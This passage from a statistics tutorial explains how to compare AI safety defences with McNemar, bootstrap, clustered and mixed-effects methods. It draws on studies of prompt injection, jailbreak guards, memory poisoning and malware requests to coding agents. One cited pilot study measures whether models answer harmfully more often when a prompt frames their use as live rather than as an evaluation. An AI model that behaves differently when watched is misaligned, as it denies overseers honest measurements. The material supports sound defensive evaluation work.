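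Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average of many scores, because the standard error formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful when the measure or the sampling scheme is complicated. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that automatically writes protective software for AI agents and tests one draft after another. A draft's score is the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completes minus the attack success rate, which McNemar's test cannot handle. After 12 tasks, the system runs a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to compare using the draft with running the agent without a defence. It drops the draft if even the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is more than 10 points worse. Twelve tasks are very few, but the wide margin makes it unlikely that the system discards a good draft.

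A permutation test gives a p-value instead of an interval. If it makes no difference which defence handles a prompt, the labels "A" and "B" are interchangeable on that prompt. The computer swaps them on each prompt with probability one half, recalculates the average difference and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. With yes-or-no marks, swapping the labels affects the average difference only on discordant pairs, and the permutation test becomes the exact McNemar test.

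The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the differences with ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. The evaluator drops zero differences, sorts the rest by absolute size and gives the smallest rank 1. The evaluator then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each defence and compares the two sums.

A separate invented benchmark has ten categories of harm with 100 prompts each. A's success rate minus B's, in points, is 22, 15, 14, 12, 9, 8, 6, 3, −4 and −5, for an average of 8. When the differences are ranked from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, the two negative ones have ranks 2 and 3, which add up to 5. There are 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to ten ranks, and in 10 of them the negative ranks add up to 5 or less. Doubling for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 20/1,024, or about 0.02. A permutation test on the average also gives about 0.02. A test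 that ignored the sizes and counted only that B is ahead in eight categories and behind in two would give 0.11.

The Wilcoxon test can favour the defence with the worse average, which is a problem when the average matters. Suppose B's success rate is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 points lower in nine categories, and 60 points higher in the tenth. B is then 1.5 points worse on average, but the larger sum of ranks favours B, with a p-value of 0.08. If the tenth category covered help with biological weapons, few people would consider B safer. A permutation test on the average would avoid this mistake, but the evaluator should also show the result for each category.

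Testing ten category averages also treats the categories as a sample from a wider range of harms. If the benchmark covers every category the evaluator cares about, the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. A paired bootstrap that resamples prompts within each category fits that case better.

### How often researchers run such tests

Statistical comparison is uncommon in published work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that presented language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. The paper also describes this 16.0% as the share that did any statistical testing, but the figure includes articles that only gave error bars, so the share that ran a test may be lower.

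The review is only a rough guide to comparisons of defences. It covers benchmarks of all kinds, including reasoning and programming, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment. It may also miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Fifteen comparisons with no defence

Li and colleagues ran paired tests on their finished software. They generated a separate protective wrapper for each of five models in each of three settings: a file system, finance and telecoms customer service. They then compared each protected model with the same model unprotected on 70 attack tasks that had played no part in generating the wrapper. The wrappers significantly reduced successful attacks in 13 of the 15 comparisons (exact McNemar test).

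For GLM-5 in finance, the drop in attack success is significant at the 5% level only if the test pairs results by task. The success rate fell from 21.4% of tasks (15 of 70) without the wrapper to 10.0% (7 of 70) with it. The separate 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The wrapper stopped 10 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 2 attacks succeeded only with it. The exact McNemar test on these 12 tasks gives a p-value of 0.039.

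Both cells without a significant result involve Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded on only 2 of 70 tasks in finance and 1 of 70 in telecoms. Even a perfect wrapper could have produced only two discordant pairs in finance, with a p-value of 0.5, so the evaluation could not have detected a benefit there.

Over all 15 cells, the wrappers stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without them, and 11 attacks succeeded only with them. This split leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect on these tasks. However, the pooled p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ is too small, because the 1,050 pairs are not independent. They come from only 210 different tasks, each given to all five models.

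Li and colleagues also point out that their tests cover only uncertainty about the tasks, not randomness in the models or in the search that produces each wrapper. The search may matter a good deal. For Kimi-K2.5 in the file system setting, two searches used the same model to design the wrapper but different set-ups for reviewing it, and the resulting wrappers had attack success rates of 18.6% and 8.6%. The different review set-ups may explain the gap, or it may be due to chance. Either way, a small p-value for one wrapper is much weaker evidence about the method that produced it than about the wrapper itself.

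It is also harder to improve on an existing defence than on no defence. Averaged over the 15 cells, the attack success rate was 10.0% with the new wrappers and 10.5% with an existing defence called Progent. The main advantage of the new wrappers was that agents completed more ordinary tasks, 79.8% compared with 56.4% under Progent. The published McNemar tests cover neither of these comparisons.

Li and colleagues conclude that any loss of usefulness in a single cell is within sampling noise, because the separate intervals with and without the wrapper overlap. But intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a difference, as in the finance example. A McNemar test on the ordinary tasks would have been a better check, although with 30 tasks per cell it could still miss a moderate loss.

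### Zero per cent against zero per cent

Zhang and colleagues used exact McNemar tests with 100 prompts per cell, which was enough to detect fairly large effects. In four cells with disguised harmful requests, a guard model lowered the attack success rate by 9, 14, 16 and 20 points. All but the 9-point reduction were significant before any correction for the number of tests.

Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 0% success rate both with and without an unrelated image attached, so this comparison could not show any difference. The provider's filter had returned empty answers to 82–93% of prompts of this type. With no discordant pairs, the approximate McNemar formula is undefined and the exact p-value is 1. The formula for the paired interval gives a width of zero, as if the two rates were known to be identical.

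A Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%, shows the uncertainty better. For 0 successes in 100 prompts, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, so one version could still be somewhat riskier than the other. Zhang and colleagues labelled the cell as saturated and excluded it from their analysis of the image's effect.

When a model refuses most harmful requests even without a defence, an evaluator needs stronger attacks or a different outcome to measure. Zhang and colleagues tested another such model and counted the prompts that the guard model blocked, rather than the attacks that succeeded. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text and none when the same words were sent as an image. The attack success rates, all at or below 6%, would not have shown this difference.

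The same study also reported a very small p-value for an effect that depended on an unrealistic set-up. The defence, ECSO, makes a model recheck its answer whenever a prompt includes an image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with harmful requests disguised as programming exercises, the attack success rate was 68% for text alone and 5% with an unrelated image attached (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸). But the recheck used the original request behind the disguise, which a defence in real use would never receive. When ECSO received only the text that an attacker would send, the rate fell by 3 percentage points, with a paired bootstrap interval from a 13-point fall to a 7-point rise.

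## Handling related prompts, repeated runs and small test sets

The exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.007 for the invented defences A and B, but it treats the 200 prompts as independent. The prompts cover only 40 behaviours, each worded in 5 ways. The five wordings of one behaviour form a cluster, a group of items whose results tend to go together. Ignoring the clusters leaves the estimated gap at 8 points but makes it look more certain than it is.

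### The design effect

When all clusters have the same size m, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here r is the correlation between two items from the same cluster. In a paired comparison, the items are the differences between A and B on each prompt. If r is 0.3 for two wordings of the same behaviour, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 200 prompts give about as much information as 91 independent ones (200/2.2). The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 2.8 to 4.1 points. The 95% interval widens to about −0.1 to 16.1 points, and the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.05.

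The value of 0.3 is invented but realistic. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. This implies an r of about 0.28 for the scores of single models. In a paired comparison, any difficulty that affects both defences equally cancels out, so r may be lower for the differences than for either defence's own results. Evaluators should calculate r from the differences.

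Even a small r matters if the clusters are large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The correlation within a repository was typically only about 0.04. Yet scores on 40 tasks from two repositories varied 1.25 times as much as scores on 40 tasks chosen at random, so the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

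The effect was much stronger on a set of maths problems generated from templates, where r was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Qiu calculates that going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. For A and B, with r at 0.3, using ten wordings per behaviour instead of five would bring the total to 400 prompts and lower the standard error from 4.1 to 3.8 points. Using 400 prompts to cover 80 behaviours in five wordings each would lower it to 2.9 points.

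### Calculating a clustered standard error

Evaluators do not have to know r in advance, because they can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results:

1. For each prompt, take the difference between the two defences (+1, 0 or −1).
2. Subtract the average difference, which is 0.08 here.
3. Add up the five results for each behaviour.
4. Square the 40 sums and add up the squares.
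5. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

As a formula, with dᵢ꜀ for the difference on prompt i of behaviour c and d̄ for the average difference:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (dᵢ꜀ − d̄) )² )

If the wordings of a behaviour tend to favour the same defence, their deviations add up before the sum is squared, which makes the standard error larger. If the results for different wordings are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

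Suppose the 32 discordant prompts are spread over the 40 behaviours as follows (all counts are invented). The net score is the number of prompts on which only A failed minus the number on which only B failed.

| Net score | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 21 | 6 | 1 |

Subtracting 0.08 from each of a behaviour's five prompts lowers its net score by 0.4. A behaviour with a score of +4 then contributes 3.6² = 12.96, and one with a score of 0 contributes 0.16. These squares add up to 67.6 across all behaviours. Dividing √67.6 by 200 gives a standard error of 4.1 points, which matches the estimate from the design effect.

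When every behaviour has the same number of wordings, the evaluator can get nearly the same answer more simply by averaging the differences within each behaviour and running a t-test on the 40 averages. The p-value is about 0.06, slightly higher because the t-test accounts for estimating the spread from only 40 values. A permutation test that swaps the labels "A" and "B" for a whole behaviour at a time gives 0.08. With any of these methods, the evidence for B is much weaker than the p-value of 0.007 indicated.

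Behaviours also belong to categories of harm, so the choice of clusters is not always obvious. Qiu recommends first fixing the mix of features such as topic and difficulty, then clustering at the level that still varies from one version of the test to another. If every version would cover the same ten categories, the behaviours are the clusters. If the ten categories are a sample from a wider range of harms, the categories are the clusters, and there are only ten.

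### Resampling whole behaviours

The cluster bootstrap gives an interval for measures that have no simple standard error, such as the success rate of the best wording. It works like the paired bootstrap, but draws 40 behaviours with replacement instead of 200 prompts. For each behaviour drawn, it includes all five prompts and their results for both defences. Drawing prompts individually would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

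The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few clusters. Qiu drew many small tests from a larger pool of problems and checked how often a 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool. On the maths problems, the cluster bootstrap's intervals did so 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On the programming tasks, they did so 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository leaves nothing to resample. This problem probably doesn't affect A's or B's result on 40 behaviours, but it would affect a result on five or ten.

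When there are few clusters, evaluators can estimate r from earlier results instead. Qiu calculated intervals that ignored the clusters, then multiplied their widths by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time on the concentrated maths tests. The correction worked less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the equivalent of best-of-K scoring. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

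### Several outputs from the same prompt

Outputs from the same prompt also form a cluster and are often highly correlated. Suppose an evaluator runs A and B five times on all 200 prompts and gets identical results each time. Counting every run as a new prompt gives 1,000 pairs, of which 120 favour B and 40 favour A. The approximate McNemar test then gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the extra runs add no information about how the defences handle other prompts.

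The remedy is to average the runs for each prompt first. If A produces harmful output in three of five runs on a prompt and B in one of five, the difference on that prompt is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The evaluator then groups the prompts by behaviour as before, and the sample is still 200 prompts from 40 behaviours.

Extra runs of each prompt reduce only the variance within prompts, not the variance between them, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) also explains. In Miller's example, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one output per prompt, two outputs reduce the variance of the average by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of outputs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

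Some evaluators take a majority vote over the runs instead of an average. This is a poor choice for attack success rates, because a defence that fails in two of every five runs on every prompt would get a rate of 0%.

A large number of outputs can come from only a few independent items. In a pilot study, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt mentions a safety evaluation. Each model produced 840 outputs from 20 items, with seven samples for each combination of two paraphrases and three framings. The main tests sensibly use the 20 items as the sample. A single item accounted for 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful outputs.

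That model gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time under the evaluation framing and 7.1% under a framing that described live use. Fourteen of the 20 items showed no difference, and the other six all differed in the same direction. The published p-value is 0.024, but an exact two-sided test with six non-zero differences cannot give a value below 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so the published figure presumably comes from a normal approximation.

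Burnat and Davidson also compared the framing effect in this model before and after post-training. Resampling whole items raised the p-value for refusals only from 0.050 to 0.062. For harmful answers the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, which they attribute to unreliable standard errors for rare events. The effect still had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples.

### Eighty pairs from at most forty conversations

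Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, studied language models that screen conversations for fraud over up to four rounds. One defence gives the model a structured summary of the people, organisations and requests involved, along with a risk score. With the summary, a measure of early refusal rose from 0.847 to 0.978 on a scale of 0 to 1. They reported a p-value of 0.0004 from a permutation test on 80 pairs.

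The 80 pairs come from two models, two random seeds and 20 test conversations per seed. The seeds determined which conversations went into the test set, so there are at most 40 different conversations, and fewer if the two sets overlap. The permutation test flips the sign of each of the 80 differences independently. But both models screened the same conversations, and if the summary helps one model on a conversation, it may well help the other.

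In a rough calculation, the published 95% interval for the improvement, 0.066 to 0.206, implies a standard error of about 0.036. If the two models' differences were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.01. If the two seeds had also selected the same 20 conversations, the design effect would be 4 and the p-value about 0.07. Both cases are extreme, and a larger run on one of the models, with 160 conversations per seed, found improvements of 0.12 and 0.11. The main result is therefore probably sound, though the p-value of 0.0004 overstates the evidence.

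A secondary result is more fragile. The models complied with the fraudster in 6 of the 80 pairs without the summary and in none with it (p = 0.032). Those six failures could come from as few as three conversations that each fooled both models. Counting each conversation once would then give an exact p-value of 2/2³, or 0.25.

The defence also increased the share of harmless conversations that the models rejected, from 36% to 84%, a change far too large for clustering to explain.

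### Questions or conversations as the unit

The choice of unit also affects the main result in a study of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent stores and later treats as fact. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how defences against memory poisoning affect the agent's performance when nobody is attacking. The agent answered 200 questions about five long conversations, with three runs per defence. Bhowmik combined the three runs into one result per question by majority vote to avoid inflating the sample size. A filter that screens each message for signs of an attack appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points.

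Bhowmik tested this gain in three ways, two of which disagree. A bootstrap that resampled questions within each conversation gave a 95% interval of 0.4 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero. The exact McNemar test, also based on questions, gave a p-value of 0.15. The two may disagree partly because the bootstrap weights each conversation equally, while McNemar's test weights each question equally.

The third test treated each of the five conversations as one unit. It took the average change in each conversation and tried all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs for these changes. Four combinations gave an overall average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value was 4/32, or 0.125. Even if accuracy had risen sharply in all five conversations, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. This test therefore can't reach 0.05 with only five conversations, so a non-significant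 result is little evidence that the filter has no effect.

There are better reasons to doubt the gain. The filter blocked only 3 of 750 messages in each run. Two other defences never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation was 6 points higher with one and 9 points higher with the other. The agent had built a separate memory for each condition, and the memories differed by chance. All questions about a conversation depend on the same memory, so a chance difference in it can affect many answers at once. The conversation is therefore a better unit of analysis than the question. More runs would help only if the memory varied between them, but in three of the conversations the runs were nearly identical.

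### Intervals for small test sets and zero counts

Most of the intervals so far assume that the average of many results follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

One simulation study used tests with known true success rates to check how often confidence intervals contained the true rate. For each of 100 rates drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. In further simulations with small samples, normal intervals contained the true value too rarely for paired comparisons and for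 clustered questions, even with clustered standard errors.

A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is small compared with the effect of ignoring clusters. In Qiu's maths test with 10 templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. But the 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the normal interval does much worse near zero, where a good defence's attack success rate should be. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 independent prompts produce no successes (0.98^100). The normal interval then runs from 0% to 0%, so it misses the true rate at least 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 100 zeros gives only zeros.

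Three other methods avoid it. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed rate. With p̂ for the observed rate, N for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, its limits are:

[ p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains every rate that an exact two-sided test would not reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the rate after S successes in N trials follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

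The table compares the methods for 100 independent prompts, in per cent.

| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 | 0.03 to 3.6 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 0.03 to 5.4 | 0.2 to 5.4 |
| 30 | 21.0 to 39.0 | 21.9 to 39.6 | 21.2 to 40.0 | 21.9 to 39.6 |

The exact upper limit for zero successes in 100 trials is the rate p at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%, so (1 − p)^100 = 0.025 and p is about 3.6%. Likewise, if a paired comparison of 100 prompts has no discordant pairs, the true share of discordant prompts could still be as high as 3.6%, so the gap between the defences could be up to 3.6 points in either direction.

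All these limits assume independent prompts. If the 100 prompts were 20 behaviours in five wordings, and the wordings of each behaviour always succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to 0 successes in 20, and the upper limit would be about 17%. We cannot tell from the results which limit is closer to the truth, because r cannot be estimated when there are no successes.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single success rate, and Bayesian methods for comparisons and clustered data. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true rates are drawn from the same distribution that those methods assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. For the success rate of one defence, the Wilson interval is an easy choice that doesn't assume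 a distribution for the true rate.

### Mixed-effects models

Averaging within prompts and clustering by behaviour is enough to compare A and B. It becomes awkward when a study has many defences, unequal numbers of runs and several overlapping kinds of group. A mixed-effects model describes all these sources of variation in one equation. For A and B it could be:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁B + uⱼ + wⱼB + vᵢ

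Here p is the chance that the output for prompt i, a wording of behaviour j, is harmful, and B is 1 for defence B and 0 for defence A. The left side is the log-odds of a harmful output, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The fixed effect β₀ is the log-odds for a typical prompt under A, and β₁ is the difference under B. The other terms are random effects: uⱼ is how easily behaviour j is elicited in general, wⱼ is how much the difference between B and A on that behaviour departs from the typical difference, and vᵢ is how effective prompt i is. The model assumes that each kind of random effect is normally distributed around zero and estimates its variance.

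Leaving out wⱼ would bring back the original problem of treating five related differences as independent evidence, because B's advantage in log-odds would then be the same for every behaviour in the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a random intercept for each prompt, equivalent to vᵢ, to handle repeated runs under several conditions. This intercept accounts for some prompts being harder than others, but does not by itself allow the effect of a condition to vary between prompts.

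Mixed-effects models are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the case for them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They first distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items the test might have included.

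The same distinction applies to attack success rates. If A and B always gave the same output to the same prompt, B's lead on these 200 prompts would be exactly 8 points, with no sampling error. The interval of −0.1 to 16.1 points estimates B's lead on requests of this kind in general, which is usually what someone choosing a defence needs to know. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

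The variances of the random effects are also informative. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On formal logic, they were less consistent on the same question. For a defence, large variation between prompts suggests that particular attacks work reliably and that developers could study and block them. Large variation between runs of the same prompt suggests that an attacker can succeed by trying again.

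Alotaibi and Ahmed used a random-intercept model to study why different safeguards fail on the same behaviours. The safeguards might share a weakness, or some behaviours might be easy to elicit whatever the defence. Accounting for how hard each behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model removed 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs that included the guard model, so much of the apparent shared weakness was a property of the behaviours.

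Keller and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and on 22 models and three benchmarks. The mixed-effects models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, often with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty, and evaluators can check some of these. A normal distribution may fit attack data poorly if a defence blocks most behaviours completely and fails often on a few. The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the fit to attack data.

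The models also need enough clusters to estimate the variances. Burnat and Davidson used clustered standard errors instead of random intercepts in their main regression because 20 items are too few to estimate the variances well. They fitted a Bayesian model with random intercepts as a robustness check, and planned a mixed-effects model for a study with at least 480 items. If A and B were tested with the same five attack templates on every behaviour, the evaluator could add a random effect for the template. But five templates would give only a very rough estimate of its variance, so the evaluator would still learn little from the 200 prompts about how well the defences work against a new template.

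## Planning sample size and reading many tests or null results

With 40 behaviours in five wordings each, an 8-point gap was only borderline evidence that defence B is safer than defence A. The evaluator could have foreseen this by calculating how many prompts the comparison needed.

### Sample size for a paired comparison

Evaluators often aim for an 80% chance (power) of detecting the difference they are looking for. For McNemar's test, the approximate number of prompts is

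n = ( 1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − d²) )² / d²

Here d is the difference you want to detect and ψ is the share of discordant prompts. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80% (1.28 would give 90%). The paired scores (+1, −1 or 0) have a standard deviation of √ψ if the defences are equally good and √(ψ − d²) if they differ by d.

In the invented example, 16% of the prompts were discordant. To detect an 8-point difference, the evaluator needs

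(1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.392)² / 0.0064 ≈ 194 prompts

Detecting 4 points takes about 783, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. If each defence faced its own separate prompts, the formula would be

n per defence = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / d²

For rates of 30% and 22%, this gives about 468 prompts per defence, compared with 194 shared ones.

The required sample depends heavily on the discordant share, which the evaluator rarely knows in advance. With the same two rates, the share could be anywhere from 8% to 52%, and the required sample would range from 96 to 636 prompts. If the defences' failures were unrelated, the share would be about 39% and the sample 474. A pilot run gives only a rough estimate of the share. If 8 of 50 pilot prompts are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8% to 29%, and at 29% the evaluator would need about 353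 prompts. Planning for the upper part of that interval is safer.

These figures also assume independent prompts. If each behaviour has several wordings, the evaluator has to multiply the figures by the design effect. With the earlier design effect of 2.2, the 194 prompts become 427, or 86 behaviours in five wordings each, more than twice as many as the example had.

### What 100 behaviours can show

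Several test sets, including JailbreakBench, have about 100 harmful behaviours. With one prompt per behaviour and paired outcomes that differ on 16% of prompts, a comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 11 percentage points or more. For an 8-point difference, the power is about 52%.

Significant differences on small test sets also tend to be overestimates. With 16 discordant pairs, a 12–4 split is an 8-point gap and has an exact p-value of 0.077. The evaluator needs at least a 13–3 split, a 10-point gap, to get below 0.05. If B's true advantage were 4 points, any significant result in its favour would show at least 2.5 times the true gap.

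The problem is worse for strong defences, because the differences between them are small. Detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 3% to 1% takes roughly 390 to 780 behaviours, depending on how much the two defences' failures overlap. A test set of 100 is therefore too small to rank two good defences, though it can still reveal a large failure.

### Comparing more than two defences

Comparing every pair of five defences takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The real chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share defences, but still far above 5%.

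The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With ten pairs the threshold is 0.005, so the difference between A and B is no longer significant on the exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.007. The mid-p version gives 0.0046, just below the threshold, which is another reason to choose the version in advance. Neither p-value accounts for the clusters, and the clustered p-value of about 0.06 is far above the threshold.

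Holm's procedure, which Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. All comparisons before that one are significant.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a weaker goal than limiting the chance of any false alarm. It limits the average share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. In the usual method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg (1995), the threshold for the k-th smallest of ten p-values is k × 0.05/10. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares significant that comparison and all those with smaller p-values.

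The table applies the three methods to ten invented p-values, treating the prompts as independent. The comparison of A against B is fourth, and the three p-values not shown are all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
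| 4 (A and B) | 0.0070 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Bonferroni finds two differences, Holm four and false discovery rate control six. Without any correction there would be seven.

Holm's procedure suits a short list of comparisons where someone may act on any single result, such as choosing which defence to deploy. Plain Bonferroni is easier to explain and to turn into confidence intervals, but there is little other reason to prefer it. False discovery rate control suits screening, for example when an evaluator checks 200 attack templates to find which deserve a closer look and can tolerate a few false leads. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, and a stricter version covers all other kinds of dependence between tests.

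The correction should cover every comparison that could have produced the headline result, including those made while searching for the best of many settings. An evaluator who names one main comparison beforehand needs no correction for it.

### Forty-five pairs of guard models

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on the same 1,445 prompts, of which 935 should have been blocked and 510 allowed. Ten models make 45 pairs, so Young used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/45, or 0.0011. The best model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, and its lead over each of the other nine was significant (p < 0.001).

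The narrowest of these leads was over WildGuard-7B, which scored 82.8%, and the separate 95% intervals for the two models overlap. The gap of 2.5 points is about 36 prompts. By the approximate McNemar formula, the p-value is below 0.001 only if there were fewer than about 120 discordant prompts, meaning prompts on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models' errors had been unrelated, there would have been nearly 390 such prompts and the p-value would have been about 0.07. The result therefore depends on the two models making mostly the same mistakes. That is plausible for two classifiers facing well-known jailbreaks, but evaluators should publish discordant counts so that readers can check.

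Even a strict correction accounts only for chance, and the ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections. On the 145 that Young added, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell to 33.8%, below WildGuard's 41.5%. Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, but notes that the new prompts may also favour attack styles that Young expected to succeed.

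### Perfect separation that misses the threshold

Sometimes a test cannot reach the corrected threshold no matter how the defences perform. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, tested a defence that adds security instructions to a coding agent's system prompt. A language model writes these instructions from examples of known attacks or from the agent's own failures. The team compared both versions with five rival defences on six models, making 60 comparisons for each type of attack. They ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on the results for each category of attack and corrected for the five rivals, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.01.

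The benchmark has 27 categories of attacks that ask the agent to run harmful commands, and 54 of the 60 comparisons on these attacks passed the significance test. It has only 8 families of requests to write malware, and 31 comparisons passed there. In another 11 malware comparisons, SkillShield did better in every family where the results differed, but the p-value was above the threshold.

The number of families explains this. If one defence does better in all k families, the signed-rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2^k, which for eight families is 2/256, or 0.0078. But the test drops ties, which occur whenever both defences score zero on a family. One tie leaves seven families, and the smallest possible p-value is then 2/128, or 0.016. The p-value also stays above 0.01 if SkillShield does even slightly worse in one family, so it must have done better in all eight families in each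 of the 31 successes.

Correcting for all 60 comparisons would have lowered the threshold to 0.0008, and no malware result could have met it. Before collecting data, evaluators can check whether a test could reach its threshold. They need at least 9 categories without ties to reach 0.005, and at least 11 to reach Young's 0.0011. The same minimums apply to the number of discordant pairs in the exact McNemar test.

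Wu and colleagues tested 80 malware requests, ten from each of eight families, so they had more data than the eight family averages. A paired permutation test that swaps the labels on individual requests would have had much finer resolution. Its conclusion would cover only these eight families, but those may be the ones a company cares about.

Counting significant results is also a poor measure of how well a defence holds up. When the team disguised the malware requests with two kinds of jailbreak, the number of significant comparisons fell from 31 to 19 with one and 12 with the other. This was partly because the gap between SkillShield and its rivals narrowed. On a 10-point severity scale, SkillShield's average rose from 0.42 to 0.56 and 0.68, while the rivals' average fell from 2.01 to 1.38 and 1.19. But ties also became more common, so in many comparisons the test could no longer reach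 the significance threshold. Most of the non-significant results still favoured SkillShield.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of fitting instructions for several kinds of attack into one prompt. Across six models, the average attack success rate was 26.5% when the instructions were joined together and 36.2% when a language model merged them (p = 0.094). A 95% interval calculated from the six differences puts merging between about 1.5 points worse and 21 points better than joining. The data are compatible with a very large improvement from merging, so they don't show that the two methods work equally well.

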